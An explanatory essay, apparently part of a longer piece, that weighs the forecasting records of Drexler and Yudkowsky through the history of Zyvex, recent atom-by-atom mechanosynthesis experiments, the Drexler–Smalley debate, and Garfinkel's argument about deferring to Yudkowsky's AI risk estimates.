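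An error of a factor of two is easier to tolerate in a short forecast than in a long one. A government that acted on a five-year forecast would have prepared only a little early if the answer was ten, but a forecast of thirty years when the answer is sixty is wrong by most of a career, or the rest of a patient's life. Doubling every forecast wait would therefore move a short AI forecast by only a few years. As a defence of Drexler, though, this point relies on events that haven't happened. The wait has already outlasted his forecast and has no known end. The sceptic offered to eat a hat if more than one item on the list came true within thirty years.

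There is some general support for the defence that Drexler is better at predicting what is possible than when it will happen. *Futurism's Track Record*, which gives impressions from many old technology predictions, finds that futurists have been far more accurate than respectable opinion about what would become feasible, provided they didn't grossly violate known physics, but often too optimistic about when. It also finds that they show little ability to predict a technology's long-term social consequences. Drexler's AI essays are partly about feasibility, since they describe systems that engineers could build. But they are also about strategy and how governments and companies would respond to such systems. Neither his successes with proteins and hypertext nor the general record of futurists gives much reason to trust his predictions on those subjects.

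The sceptic objected that this defence concedes too much, because Drexler's persuasive arguments about the shape of the future were exactly what had turned out badly wrong. That goes too far when applied to the assembler, since a missed date doesn't show that it is impossible. It is a fairer criticism of Drexler's whole picture in 1995, in which assemblers, revived patients and uploads had all arrived by 2026. That picture would have been a poor guide for anyone planning for the 2020s.

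The sceptic also pointed out that hundreds of people write about AI, many with more expertise and no such errors in their past. Some of them have no errors because they have no old forecasts. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, observes that only a tiny fraction of the people now making forecasts decades ahead have a record that anyone could check. Luu therefore graded an independently chosen set, the well-known futurists on a Wikipedia list whose predictions were old enough to judge, and most did poorly. A writer with no record should not be treated as if they had a perfect one. Before looking at the arguments, the best guess is that such a writer is near the average for similar forecasters, which is low for futurists. Drexler's misses should put him below other writers by the difference between his record and that average, which is smaller than the difference between his record and a perfect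 one.

Drexler's successes also need to be compared with other forecasts. Admirers credit him with foreseeing millions of AI systems rather than one enormous mind, and with predicting that deep learning would remain the method behind them. Another commentator replied that a list of hits and misses doesn't measure skill, because it leaves out what other forecasters would have said. Deep learning was already dominant, so predicting that it would stay dominant required no special insight. The forecast of many systems is more to his credit, because much of the writing on AI risk at the time described a single one.

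The admirer asked people only to read Drexler and judge his arguments, not to defer to him, so Drexler's record matters less, though it still matters. Many intelligent readers judged the arguments of *Engines of Creation* for themselves and came to expect assemblers within their lifetimes, so finding Drexler convincing is little protection against error. But in 1986 readers could check his claims only against calculations and analogies with biology, while readers of his AI essays can compare his claims with existing systems.

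## Zyvex and the attempt to build an assembler

Unlike most people who forecast the assembler in the 1990s, Jim Von Ehr, a Texas software entrepreneur, risked his own money on it. McKay (2000) writes in *Lab Rat*, a column for the magazine Red Herring, that Von Ehr made his fortune in 1994 by selling his company's drawing program for $69 million, and that a speech by Drexler the same year won him over to the idea. He looked for someone to start a nanotechnology company, found nobody both interested and capable, and in 1997 founded Zyvex himself in Richardson, Texas, to build an assembler.

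Zyvex is the nearest thing to an experimental test of Drexler's forecasts. It had money and a laboratory, and by 2000 it employed Ralph Merkle, who had designed molecular machine parts with Drexler.

### The schedule and the products

Von Ehr calculated that he could spend $2 million a year indefinitely, and he expected an assembler within 10 to 15 years, between 2007 and 2012. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints the first design from the company's website. An engineer would draw an object on a computer, and software would break the drawing into molecular building blocks and work out the order of assembly. The computer would direct a huge number of tiny arms, each moving one block at a time. The arms would stand on a base that supplied power, instructions and raw material. The first assembler could be crude, because its main purpose was to build a better one.

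Zyvex Labs' white paper *Molecular Nanotechnology* lists what the company still needed: arms that could hold a molecule in exactly the right place, reactions that would work when an arm pushed two molecules together, and a way to run immense numbers of arms at once. It calls nanotechnology "almost certain to spring upon the world in the next twenty years". The paper is undated but quotes congressional testimony from June 1999, so the twenty years probably ended around 2020.

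The company began in July 1997 with one physicist and an atomic force microscope in a room of 400 square feet, according to D Magazine's *The Nano Revolution*. In 1999, working with Washington University in St. Louis, it picked up single atoms but couldn't put them down where it wanted. Von Ehr decided that the microscope was not precise enough and divided the research among three groups. Chemists would try to bond atoms together, a second group would study the properties of individual atoms, and engineers would build a larger model of the assembler from micromachines, which are silicon parts a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Chip factories can make such parts, but they turned out to be too busy supplying the mobile phone industry.

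In October 2000 Von Ehr told Witze (2000), of the Dallas Morning News, that somebody would inevitably have an assembler in 50 years, and that with a push "we might be there in 10 years". Foresight Institute's *Zyvex profiled by Forbes* gives a staff of 15 in 1999 and 29 a year later, with plans to double every year. In 2001 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology awarded Zyvex $25 million over five years, but for work on micromachines rather than atoms. In October 2002 a trade newspaper ran a headline that reads in part "Nanobots? That's for another day", according to Zyvex Labs' list of its press coverage.

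Zyvex patented a method it called exponential assembly, in which one micromachined arm would put together a second from ready-made parts, the two would put together two more, and so on. This is much easier than what Drexler had in mind, because a chip factory still has to make all the parts.

A Zyvex executive testified at a congressional hearing in December 2003 that Von Ehr had spent $34 million of his own money on nanotechnology, more than twice what his original $2 million a year would have come to (House Committee on Science, *Nanotechnology Research and Development*, 2004). According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Von Ehr announced a new ten-year plan for an assembler three months later, which would run to 2014, and admitted that he had been forced to revise an earlier, more ambitious plan.

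By 2006 Zyvex had yearly sales of $10.3 million but was not yet profitable. It sold tools for handling very small samples, and a carbon nanotube additive that let a sports company make bicycle handlebars 15 to 20% lighter. These products were nanotechnology in the broad sense. Von Ehr complained to D Magazine that he had told his scientists only roughly what to do. When he asked them to use a machine to build a similar one, they would ask what the parts looked like, how big they were and what forces they had to bear, and he couldn't answer. Drexler's *Nanosystems* described a finished factory, but nobody had a parts list for the first crude machine that would lead to it.

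The government later shut down the programme behind the $25 million award. According to the Science History Institute, which recorded Von Ehr's recollections, he then dismissed the company's president, split the company into three and sold one part. Zyvex Labs, which continued the atomic work, now makes a tool that draws patterns on silicon by removing chosen hydrogen atoms from its surface. Zyvex Labs' *The World's 1st Sub-Nanometer Resolution Lithography System* advertises the tool to builders of quantum computers, and John Randall of Zyvex Labs told Dallas Innovates that it isn't meant for manufacturing. Zyvex Labs' *Atomically-Precise Manufacturing for 2D-Designed Materials* (2019), a progress report to the US Department of Energy, gives the target as an atomically precise circuit of one square micrometre, on a budget of $2.9 million. A silicon surface of that size has about seven million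 atoms in its top layer.

Von Ehr's expected date moved from 2007–2012 to 2010 and then to 2014, so an assembler stayed roughly ten years away for the company's first seven years. He stood to lose tens of millions of dollars if he was wrong, which suggests that the early dates weren't just careless talk. But no one who expected to wait sixty years would have founded Zyvex, so the company's schedule was likely to come from someone unusually optimistic.

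### The Feynman Grand Prize

In *From Lab to Market*, Von Ehr (2017) lists helping to endow the Feynman Prize among his contributions to the field. The Foresight Institute gives annual Feynman prizes for research, and in the mid-1990s it added a $250,000 Grand Prize, which nobody has won. The winner must build both a robotic arm that moves under precise control and fits inside a cube 100 nanometres wide, and a computing device that adds two eight-bit numbers and fits inside a cube 50 nanometres wide.

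The prize is a useful yardstick because Foresight fixed the conditions in advance, and because they require much less than an assembler. The arm doesn't have to make anything, let alone a copy of itself. It would still be hard to build, since a diamond cube 100 nanometres wide contains about 176 million atoms. Commercial chip technology can't make the adder small enough either. The adder needs a couple of hundred transistors, which at the density of the best commercial chips would cover a square nearly a micrometre wide, well over ten times the prize's limit.

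### From xenon atoms to carbon pairs

When *Nanotech* (Platt, 1993) surveyed American laboratories for Wired, the best-known result was still IBM's 1990 lettering in xenon atoms, made with a scanning tunneling microscope. Merkle told Platt that using such microscopes to manipulate molecules was "like trying to build a wristwatch with a sharpened stick". The main results since then have come from several separate lines of work.

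| Year | Result | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | IBM researchers arrange xenon atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope | 35 atoms, not bonded to one another |
| 1991 | Nadrian Seeman's group gets DNA to assemble itself into the frame of a cube | Edges of about 7 nanometres |
| 1999 | Researchers at Cornell use a microscope tip to bond carbon monoxide to an iron atom | One bond at a time |
| 1999 | Ben Feringa's group makes a molecule that keeps turning one way under light | One rotating part |
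| 2003 | Researchers in Osaka lift a silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone | One atom |
| 2006 | Paul Rothemund folds a long DNA strand into flat shapes of his own design | About 100 nanometres, several hundred thousand atoms |
| 2013 | David Leigh's group makes a molecular ring that joins amino acids in a set order | Three amino acids, over many hours |
| 2025 | CBN Nano Technologies pulls chosen hydrogen atoms off silicon mechanically | 27 of 28 trials |
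| 2026 | CBN Nano Technologies places pairs of carbon atoms on silicon | Up to 18 carbon atoms |

The xenon atoms only rested on the metal, held by a weak attraction. An assembler has to make strong bonds, and for decades the microscope's own tip stood in the way. Microscopists often prepare a tip by touching it to a surface, which leaves an unknown clump of atoms at the end. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, got round this by swapping the roles of tip and sample. They work for CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, and Merkle is one of them. Their method works like this:

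1. Chemists make a tall, stiff molecule with three legs and, at the top, a pair of carbon atoms under a cap of iodine. Many of these molecules stand scattered on a silicon surface.
2. A silicon chip with a flat top takes the place of the usual sharp tip. Each standing molecule acts as a tip and produces an image of the chip, so the researchers can see the arrangement of atoms they will work on.
3. A higher voltage knocks the iodine off one molecule and exposes the reactive carbon pair.
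4. The researchers turn the voltage to zero and bring the chip closer in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair. They take a new image after each step and stop when something has changed.

In the 2025 experiment, the carbon pair pulled a single chosen hydrogen atom off the chip. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes using the same molecule to build carbon structures on the chip. The team first removed two neighbouring hydrogen atoms from the chip. The carbon pair bonded to the bare silicon, and when the chip drew back, the pair's bond to its own molecule snapped, leaving the pair on the chip. Nine such transfers made an X of 18 carbon atoms. The team also added a second pair to one already in place to make a chain of four carbon atoms.

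Cowie and colleagues report that placing two four-carbon chains side by side takes four transfers, which succeeded in 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of attempts. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance of finishing the pattern without an error. That is very good for single-molecule chemistry, and the work is the clearest demonstration of mechanosynthesis so far.

CBN's apparatus is still a very long way from a machine that builds machines. Drexler and Merkle's robot arm, as Platt described it in 1993, would contain about four million atoms. If CBN's method could place them two at a time, the arm would take two million transfers. For an even chance of completing them all without a mistake, the researchers would need an error rate of about one in three million, but the first step in the carbon experiments fails about once in fifteen. Errors they can see and repair matter less. But if each transfer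 took an hour, building the arm would take about 230 years. The apparatus also makes none of its own parts. Chemists synthesise the standing molecules by ordinary chemistry, and each molecule delivers one carbon pair. The work takes place in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, inside an instrument trillions of times larger than the product.

Other groups are automating similar work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. Much more money goes to building larger machines. *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch* (Popa, 2026) describes Atomic Machines, a company that builds micromachines directly from computer code. Despite its name, the company works at about the scale Zyvex retreated to, and it has raised three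 to four times as much as Zyvex had by 2006, adjusted for inflation.

### Drexler and Smalley

The best-known argument over whether an assembler could work was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, the chemist who had given Wired the earliest date of its five experts. Smalley objected that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky. Fingers are made of atoms, so they can't be smaller than the atoms they handle, and the atoms would stick to them. He explained the deeper problem to Pescovitz in 1997. When two molecules react, 10 or 20 atoms near the new bond have to move in the right way. Each can move in three directions, so the machine has to control up to 60 motions at once. But in the same interview he said "I think you can do it" with a catalyst or an enzyme at the end of the finger.

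*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the four letters in which the two men debated the idea. Drexler replied that he had never proposed using fingers to handle single atoms. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes guide reactions without them, and that an assembler would likewise only hold whole molecules in position. Smalley asked where the enzymes would come from. He said that they need water, and that nothing that works in water can make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern industry. Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes or water. Conveyors and arms would bring molecules together in a closed space and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart.

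Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but mostly not the one you want, and that the reactions that would work reliably this way were likely to make up "a very, very short list".

In the Ottawa experiments, mechanical positioning gave the intended product in at least 84% of attempts at every step, with no water and no enzyme, so Smalley was wrong to think that this could not work without something like an enzyme. His remark about the short list has not been refuted. The two papers show one kind of removal and one kind of addition, both using the same specially designed molecule, while a factory would need many reactions, all of them far more reliable.

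Smalley's and Drexler's letters give little indication of when an assembler might be built. Smalley had told Pescovitz that there was "no sensible way" of saying when the field would take off. Drexler wrote that molecular manufacturing would need a coordinated engineering programme and could not come from "a collection of uncoordinated science projects". No such programme existed in 2003, so by his own argument nobody was on course to build an assembler.

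### The political explanation

In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, the physicist Richard Jones sorts explanations of the delay into political, practical and conceptual ones. The political explanation is that a conservative scientific establishment blocked the idea and spent the money on conventional materials science. J. Storrs Hall, who told Wired in 1995 to expect an assembler by 2010, argues this at length in the book *Where Is My Flying Car?*. Hall says that once large public funds were available for nanotechnology, established researchers relabelled their existing work as nanotechnology and had a strong incentive to discredit the outsider who had made the name famous.

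There is good evidence that the money went elsewhere. Roco (2023), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at 20 years*, gives the US programme's first annual budget as $464 million and its total spending by 2023 as about $40 billion. Roco, who led the programme, told Witze in 2000 that none of the $422 million the government had invested by then would go towards an assembler. Some existing research was also relabelled. The House Committee on Science noted in 2003 that the budget's growth was hard to measure because some existing work had "evolved into nanotechnology research". Some chemists were openly hostile to the idea of an assembler, which one of Smalley's colleagues at Rice told Witze was "anathema" to a chemist. Smalley also worried that frightening stories about self-copying machines would turn the public against the whole field, so he had a motive for opposing the idea apart from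 the chemistry.

Jones is unconvinced, for two reasons. First, science has no central authority, and a young researcher who proved a Nobel laureate wrong would build a career on it. Second, the quarrel was largely American, so it doesn't explain why China hasn't built an assembler if building one is easy.

The first reply answers the claim that the research was suppressed better than the claim that it was neglected. A young chemist can become famous for one surprising reaction, but is unlikely to become famous for a fourth year of work on a conveyor that is useless until forty other parts exist. The second reply is weaker than it looks. According to Roco, the American programme had partly inspired nanotechnology work in about 80 countries by 2005, and those countries may have copied its priorities as well as its name. Japan supports Jones's argument better, because its trade ministry was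 already backing nanotechnology in 1992, long before Smalley's attack, and that work did not produce an assembler.

Zyvex's history does not fit the political account well. The company had private money and a believer in charge, yet by 2000 it was having trouble placing atoms, before Smalley published his objections in *Scientific American* and before the federal programme had spent much. The $25 million award in 2001 also shows that the government did not shut the company out.

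The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey offers a different political explanation, one that doesn't involve suppression. McCluskey thinks Drexler assumed that at least one government could still run something like the Manhattan Project, when the United States had that ability only from about 1940 to 1969. Private investors wouldn't fund the work instead, because they would have to wait perhaps 10 to 20 years and might not profit, since the first assemblers would help everyone else to build better ones. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also quotes a call for "a peacetime Manhattan Project", and names Zyvex as the only company whose explicit long-term aim was to design an assembler.

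The Manhattan Project cost about $35 billion in today's money. The national nanotechnology programme has spent a comparable sum, but through more than thirty agencies with different aims. Zyvex had raised a little over $40 million by 2006, roughly a five-hundredth of the cost of the bomb after adjusting for inflation. Its failure shows that a small, determined effort was not enough, but is little evidence of what a very large one would have done. McCluskey concedes that the comparison with the Manhattan Project probably overstates the difficulty, unless someone wanted the assembler within three years.

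To distinguish the political explanation from the others, someone would have to fund a single assembler project generously for about a decade. If only money and coordination were missing, the project should move quickly from patterns of carbon atoms to working parts. If it spent the decade on one laboratory problem after another, as Zyvex did on a small scale, the practical explanation would be more plausible.

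### The practical explanation

Jones says that many experimental scientists outside the United States found the idea exciting but thought Drexler and his followers had underestimated how hard it would be to carry out. Jones listed six practical challenges in 2005 and has seen little progress on them since.

Contamination is one such problem. In a vacuum chamber at a billionth of atmospheric pressure, a stray gas molecule hits any given reactive site, such as the bare carbon pair on one of CBN's molecules, about once a second. In an excellent laboratory vacuum, where the pressure is a million times lower, this happens about once in twelve days. If every molecule that hits the site sticks, a researcher who needs an hour per step will lose about one step in 280 to contamination, which is tolerable. But if a machine exposes a thousand reactive sites for an hour in the same vacuum, the chance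 that all of them stay clean is under 3%.

Contamination would be a much smaller problem for a fast machine. At Drexler's rate of a million operations a second, each site is exposed for about a microsecond, and the chance of a hit is about one in a trillion. This may be why contamination looked manageable in calculations about the finished factory, even though it is a serious problem for the slow machines that would have to come first.

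In an online discussion of why the assembler was never built, an engineer asked what would stop people from building one inside a box that keeps out dirt. At the same excellent vacuum, a box one micrometre wide would have only about a one in thirty million chance of containing a stray molecule. A physicist whose doctoral work used scanning tunnelling microscopes answered that the dirt would come from inside the box. The factory's raw material might be a reactive gas such as acetylene, some of which would leak past the seals and stick to the machinery. Even a molecule that rests on the machinery without bonding to it can shift a nearby carbon atom by 10 picometres, which slightly raises the chance of a bond in the wrong place. If the product bonds to the machine, the next movement tears atoms out of both.

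They also disagreed about positioning. The physicist expected that a device for handing out atoms one at a time would sometimes run backwards, because heat keeps everything at this scale in motion. The engineer proposed putting more energy behind each step. With twenty units of thermal energy per step, the device slips back about once in 485 million steps, or every eight minutes at a million steps a second. With forty units, it slips about once in 7,500 years. That largely solves the problem for one device, but it produces more waste heat. Drexler's three-hour factory would have about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices, so even at forty units it would have about 20,000 slips a second. It would need spare parts and a way to work around failures.

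Other participants pointed out that a self-copying machine doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it makes, on average, more than one working copy before it breaks. The engineer noted that an early ironworker, with lumpy metal and stone hammers, could have given equally good reasons why nobody would ever make gears. The physicist replied that you may never find out whether the problem is the engineering or the design itself, and that you can spend a long time sure that only the engineering is left when the design is at fault.

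Cowie and colleagues report that 24 of 351 attempted transfers failed. In nine of those, the carbon pair pulled a hydrogen atom off the chip instead of bonding where it should. The team suggests that the molecule may bend sideways or that the aim may be slightly off.

The history of the microscope tip also supports the practical explanation. Zyvex wrote in early 2004 that placing molecules one by one would not be viable until someone had dependable, molecularly precise tools. Barrera and colleagues reported such a tool 21 years later, and the first carbon patterns followed within six months. The lack of one had delayed this route for decades. A larger budget might have produced it sooner, so both explanations could be true.

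### The conceptual explanation

Jones suspects that Drexler took the wrong lesson from biology. Cells are proof that molecular machines can exist, but they don't work like small factories. In the warm, wet interior of a cell, heat jostles every part, surfaces stick together, and water is so viscous at that scale that inertia hardly matters. The physicist Edward Purcell calculated in 1977 that a bacterium that stops swimming coasts for less than the width of an atom. Living machines make use of these conditions. Their parts drift together and assemble themselves, and they work by changing shape. The bacterium's motor, which Platt says turns at about 15,000 revolutions a minute, is made of protein and grows in place.

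Jones points out that the approaches that have made progress are those inspired by biology, such as Seeman's DNA structures and the molecular motors for which Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The tiny fatty capsules that carry the RNA in some covid vaccines also assemble themselves. Rothemund's folded DNA of 2006 contained several hundred thousand atoms in a planned arrangement, while the best mechanosynthesis of 2026 placed 18. But DNA designers can place only DNA and what they attach to it. Some of their lead may come from being able to order strands from companies that already made them for biologists, rather than from better principles.

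Drexler's answer to Smalley also applies to Jones's conceptual objection. Drexler's factory would be dry, sealed and stiff, so most of what Jones says about the cell would not apply inside it. The objection is therefore strong against robots that swim through the blood but much weaker against a sealed factory. It still removes some of the support that Drexler drew from biology, because cells are soft machines that work in water, and so are not evidence that stiff machines work in a vacuum.

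One way to tell whether the design is wrong or just hard to carry out could be to look at how the error rate changes as structures grow. If the difficulty is practical, better tools should reduce errors even in large, crowded structures, whereas errors from a wrong design should keep rising with size however clean the tools are. In the Ottawa data, success fell from 93% for the first carbon pair to 84% for the last and most crowded one, but with only 32 attempts at that last step, the drop could be chance.

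The other test is whether anyone can build a working moving part. Drexler and Merkle's bearings and gears run well in simulation, but nobody has made one. If researchers built a stiff bearing a few nanometres wide and it turned without seizing or rearranging its atoms, the conceptual explanation would be much weaker. If the first machine able to build another were made of protein or DNA, Jones would have been right about the route, and Drexler's original 1981 proposal, which began with proteins, would look better than the factory he designed later.

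## Yudkowsky's 2010 date for nanotechnology and Garfinkel's argument from it

In January 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 19, was afraid that a company called Zyvex was about to build nanotechnology, by which he meant Drexler's assemblers and whatever they could make. Zyvex had about fifteen employees and could not yet place individual atoms precisely. In *Re: Major Technologies* (1999), a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky described his hope of saving humanity from nanotechnology by building an AI first, and said he wouldn't ask for more time "because Zyvex won't wait".

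In an essay he last revised that year, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and reported that Drexler was by then giving a date of about 2013. He thought the technology was powerful enough to destroy the planet, and that someone was virtually certain to misuse it on purpose. He argued that civilisation would keep changing until it either created superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human one, or wiped itself out, so he badly wanted superintelligence to come first. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), an online post by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, quotes the essay at length and uses its old forecast to question Yudkowsky's present ones.

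In a message of January 1999, he explained how he expected the disaster to happen. Nanotechnology's first uses would be entirely destructive. Defences might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but not ones designed as weapons. These weapons would be more destructive than nuclear ones, easier to develop in secret, and more rewarding to whoever struck first, so the threat of retaliation would not prevent war. A nuclear power that saw a rival getting close to building them might attack first. Yudkowsky concluded that "the world will blow up" and called this "the logical consequence."

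### The evidence for 2010

Part of Yudkowsky's case was that laboratories could already make any DNA sequence they liked and turn it into the matching protein. He wrote that with a time machine, 100K of information from the future could specify a protein that would build a device that would give us nanotechnology overnight. That may be true, but it also shows how much information was missing. If he meant 100 kilobytes, there are about 10^240,000 different messages of that length, and being able to make any of them doesn't help anyone find the right one. Researchers have since become very good at designing proteins, but they still don't know which proteins would build an assembler.

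He also relied on atomic force probes, which he said could put single atoms "anywhere we like" and had recently formed chemical bonds. He overstated what the probes could do. IBM had moved atoms without bonding them, the Cornell group had made one bond at a time, and 27 years later the best result is still a pattern of 18 carbon atoms.

The only quantitative evidence in the quoted passages pointed to a date much later than 2010. Yudkowsky remembered a graph, on a web page that had since vanished, of the smallest piece of material people could manipulate. The line reached the size of an atom in about 2035. He set that date aside because the graph predated the scanning tunnelling microscope and the xenon lettering. But if the microscope already let people manipulate single atoms by 1990, they had reached the graph's endpoint and no assembler had followed. The graph measured how small a thing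 people could move, not how soon they could build a machine that moves things by itself.

Finally, he took "artificial atoms" as the surest sign that nanotechnology was close. These are specks of semiconductor that trap electrons in fixed energy levels, much as an atom does. They are useful in electronics, but they can't grip or place a molecule. All of this evidence concerned tools and materials that existed in 1999. Yudkowsky's date depended almost entirely on how long it would take to get from them to an assembler, and he had no estimate of that.

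### The odds he gave

Drexler never said how sure he was of his dates, so judging his calibration means first guessing his confidence. Yudkowsky (2000) did give probabilities in *The Plan to Singularity*, with a 95% chance of nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance of it arriving between 2007 and 2015, and a midpoint of 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier, citing reports of breakthroughs and announcements of large investments. If the investments were those of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, they were no reason to move it, since none of that money was going towards an assembler.

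The figures were conditional on progress continuing at its current rate and on no superintelligence arriving first to speed it up. Neither condition excuses the miss, because no superintelligence arrived before 2020 and work on probes and proteins continued. A well-calibrated forecaster misses a 95% range only one time in twenty.

Yudkowsky explained that he had started from Drexler's date of 2015 in a 1995 Wired article, interpolated between the experts' guesses and adjusted for later news. If he meant Wired's panel of five, he stayed close to their average of 2011 but ignored most of their disagreement. Donald Brenner, one of the five, had predicted 2025. If each expert gets a fifth of the weight, and Brenner's date was as likely to be too early as too late, his answer alone puts a 10% probability on dates after 2025. Yudkowsky's range left 5% for all dates before 2002 or after 2020. He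 took his central date from older and better-qualified people, but his mistake was to be much surer of it than their answers justified.

### The early AI dates

In the same document, Yudkowsky predicted AI in 2020 if nobody made a special effort. He expected nanotechnology ten years earlier, so he wanted to speed up AI. He proposed to finish a "seed AI", a program that could redesign itself to become more intelligent, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He said plainly that this was a deadline for beating nanotechnology and not the most likely date, so it would be unfair to score it as a forecast.

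He and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to carry out the work. In 2001, Garfinkel reports, the institute forecast that its final AI would "reach transhumanity", or become more than human, between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The forecast failed, as the institute had built no such AI by 2020.

That January a reader had noticed that Yudkowsky's date for the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, which he called the Singularity, seemed to have moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky gave his reasons in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001):

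- He believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers, without the whole world's computing power.
- He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Brain cells fire only about 200 times a second, and he thought the brain used its billions of cells mainly to make up for their slowness.
- Nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, as had cognitive science and commercial AI to a lesser extent.
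- He had stopped asking how late the Singularity could possibly come and started asking when he would need to act in order to be ahead of it.

The last reason changed the date without any new information about AI. The third reason shows that the failures of the nanotechnology and AI forecasts are partly the same failure, because he moved the AI date earlier when he thought nanotechnology was speeding up.

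| Written | Event | Date | How sure he was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology | No later than 2010 | "My own guess" |
| 2000 | Nanotechnology | 2002–2020 | 95% |
| 2000 | AI, without a special effort | 2020 | A best guess |
| January 2001 | The Singularity | About 2008, and by 2020 at the latest | 2025 "ridiculously far beyond" it |
| 2001 | The institute's AI surpasses humans | 2005–2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | "only a guess" |

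Yudkowsky's 2020 date for AI looks much better in 2026 than his 2010 date for nanotechnology, but he was wrong about how AI would be built. In *The Plan to Singularity* he expected a seed AI to need a huge amount of brilliant programming, and rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. Deep learning is much closer to the approach he rejected.

### Garfinkel's argument

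Garfinkel wrote his post in 2022, after Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended, was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this estimate because of who held it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In 1999 Yudkowsky believed that a new technology would soon arrive and by default wipe out humanity. His present belief about AI has the same form.
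2. He held the first belief after a lot of thought, and confidently enough that it was a large part of the reason for founding the institute.
3. The technology did not arrive.
4. Later cases suggest that he still tends to state dramatic views too confidently, and as far as Garfinkel knows he has never publicly taken the misses into account.
5. His estimate of the risk from AI therefore deserves no more weight than that of anyone else who is clever and has thought about the subject for a long time.

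Garfinkel's conclusion is modest. He recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments and thinks the danger deserves extremely serious attention. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in per cent.

Yudkowsky had used similar reasoning himself. In November 1999, another member of a mailing list was "99.something %" sure that a fully rational AI would kill everyone. In *Re: NANO: Custom molecules (gulp!)* (1999), Yudkowsky asked him to imagine two people with rival theories on a disputed question that nobody could yet check, one 70% sure and the other 99% sure. He then asked, "Which one is more likely to be totally wrong?" Yudkowsky published his own 95% range for nanotechnology five weeks later.

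Only the nanotechnology forecast and the 2001 estimate are clear misses, and the later cases in Garfinkel's fourth step are harder to score. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described his usual picture of the future as "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team with some deep insights and little computing power would write an AI that could reprogram itself, and the AI would then rapidly outgrow everyone else. Garfinkel thinks AI progress since then counts heavily against this picture, because it has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a sudden jump may still come. The other cases concern arguments for AI risk that Garfinkel considers weaker than Yudkowsky did, but that many researchers still accept.

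Garfinkel calls the examples "cherry-picked" and says that a full survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. How much this matters depends on how many forecasts there were to pick from. A reader might think it equally likely that Yudkowsky's 95% ranges contain the truth 95% of the time or only half the time. If one forecast chosen at random turns out to be a miss, the reader's belief in the second possibility should rise from 50% to 91%. If a critic instead searched ten such forecasts to find a miss, it should rise only to 71%, because even a well-calibrated forecaster would have at least one miss in ten forecasts about 40% of the time.

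Ten is probably too many here. Yudkowsky has organised his working life around very few forecasts, and only two of them, nanotechnology by 2020 and his institute's AI by 2020, have come due. A critic looking for a miss among two forecasts is hardly selecting, so the reader should end up at about 88%. This estimate treats the two forecasts as independent, which they weren't, but it shows why the admission of cherry-picking weakens the nanotechnology example less than it would weaken a list of minor mistakes.

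### Youth, disavowal and hedging

The most common reply is that Yudkowsky was barely 20. One defender compared Garfinkel's post to digging up someone's high-school essay on communism. Garfinkel had mentioned Yudkowsky's age, and argued that 20 is not all that young and that Yudkowsky had thought a great deal about the subject and devoted his career to it. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky says he had lived with the prospect of nanotechnology since he was 11.

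Yudkowsky's youth is a poor explanation for the date, because four of the five experts on Wired's panel were wrong by more than a decade, and they were established scientists and engineers. It better explains his narrow range, since young people often haven't yet seen many of their confident predictions fail. His age is therefore a reason to expect that he has since become better calibrated, though someone would still have to check.

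Yudkowsky has also disowned the early work. On his website, he tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and elsewhere he calls everything he wrote up to 2002 obsolete. The failed forecast is still part of his record, but people who understand their mistakes are less likely to repeat them. Garfinkel complains that when Yudkowsky writes about his early errors, he mostly explains why he took so long to see the danger of misaligned AI, and doesn't discuss why he had been so sure that nanotechnology was about to end the world.

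He comes closest in a later dialogue about AI forecasts, in which he mentions "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 expected a seed AI in 2020 and a nanotechnological war before 2015. A character objects that the futurist gave no probabilities. Yudkowsky answers that almost nobody gave them in 1999, and that it is unreasonable to hold a 19-year-old to standards that his community adopted later.

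That defence doesn't fit what he wrote at the time. In *The Plan to Singularity*, published on 1 January 2000, he gave his probabilities for nanotechnology and recommended stating beliefs as "curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties". He already had the right method, but his curve was far too narrow, so giving a distribution would not protect him from the same mistake today.

Yudkowsky seems to have changed how he handles dates. He has since said that naming particular years does more harm than good, and that he avoids turning his intuitions about timing into probabilities because the numbers might be worse than the intuitions. This may prevent another miss like the 2010 date, but it leaves readers with less to check. It also doesn't address Garfinkel's main concern, which was Yudkowsky's near-certainty about the outcome.

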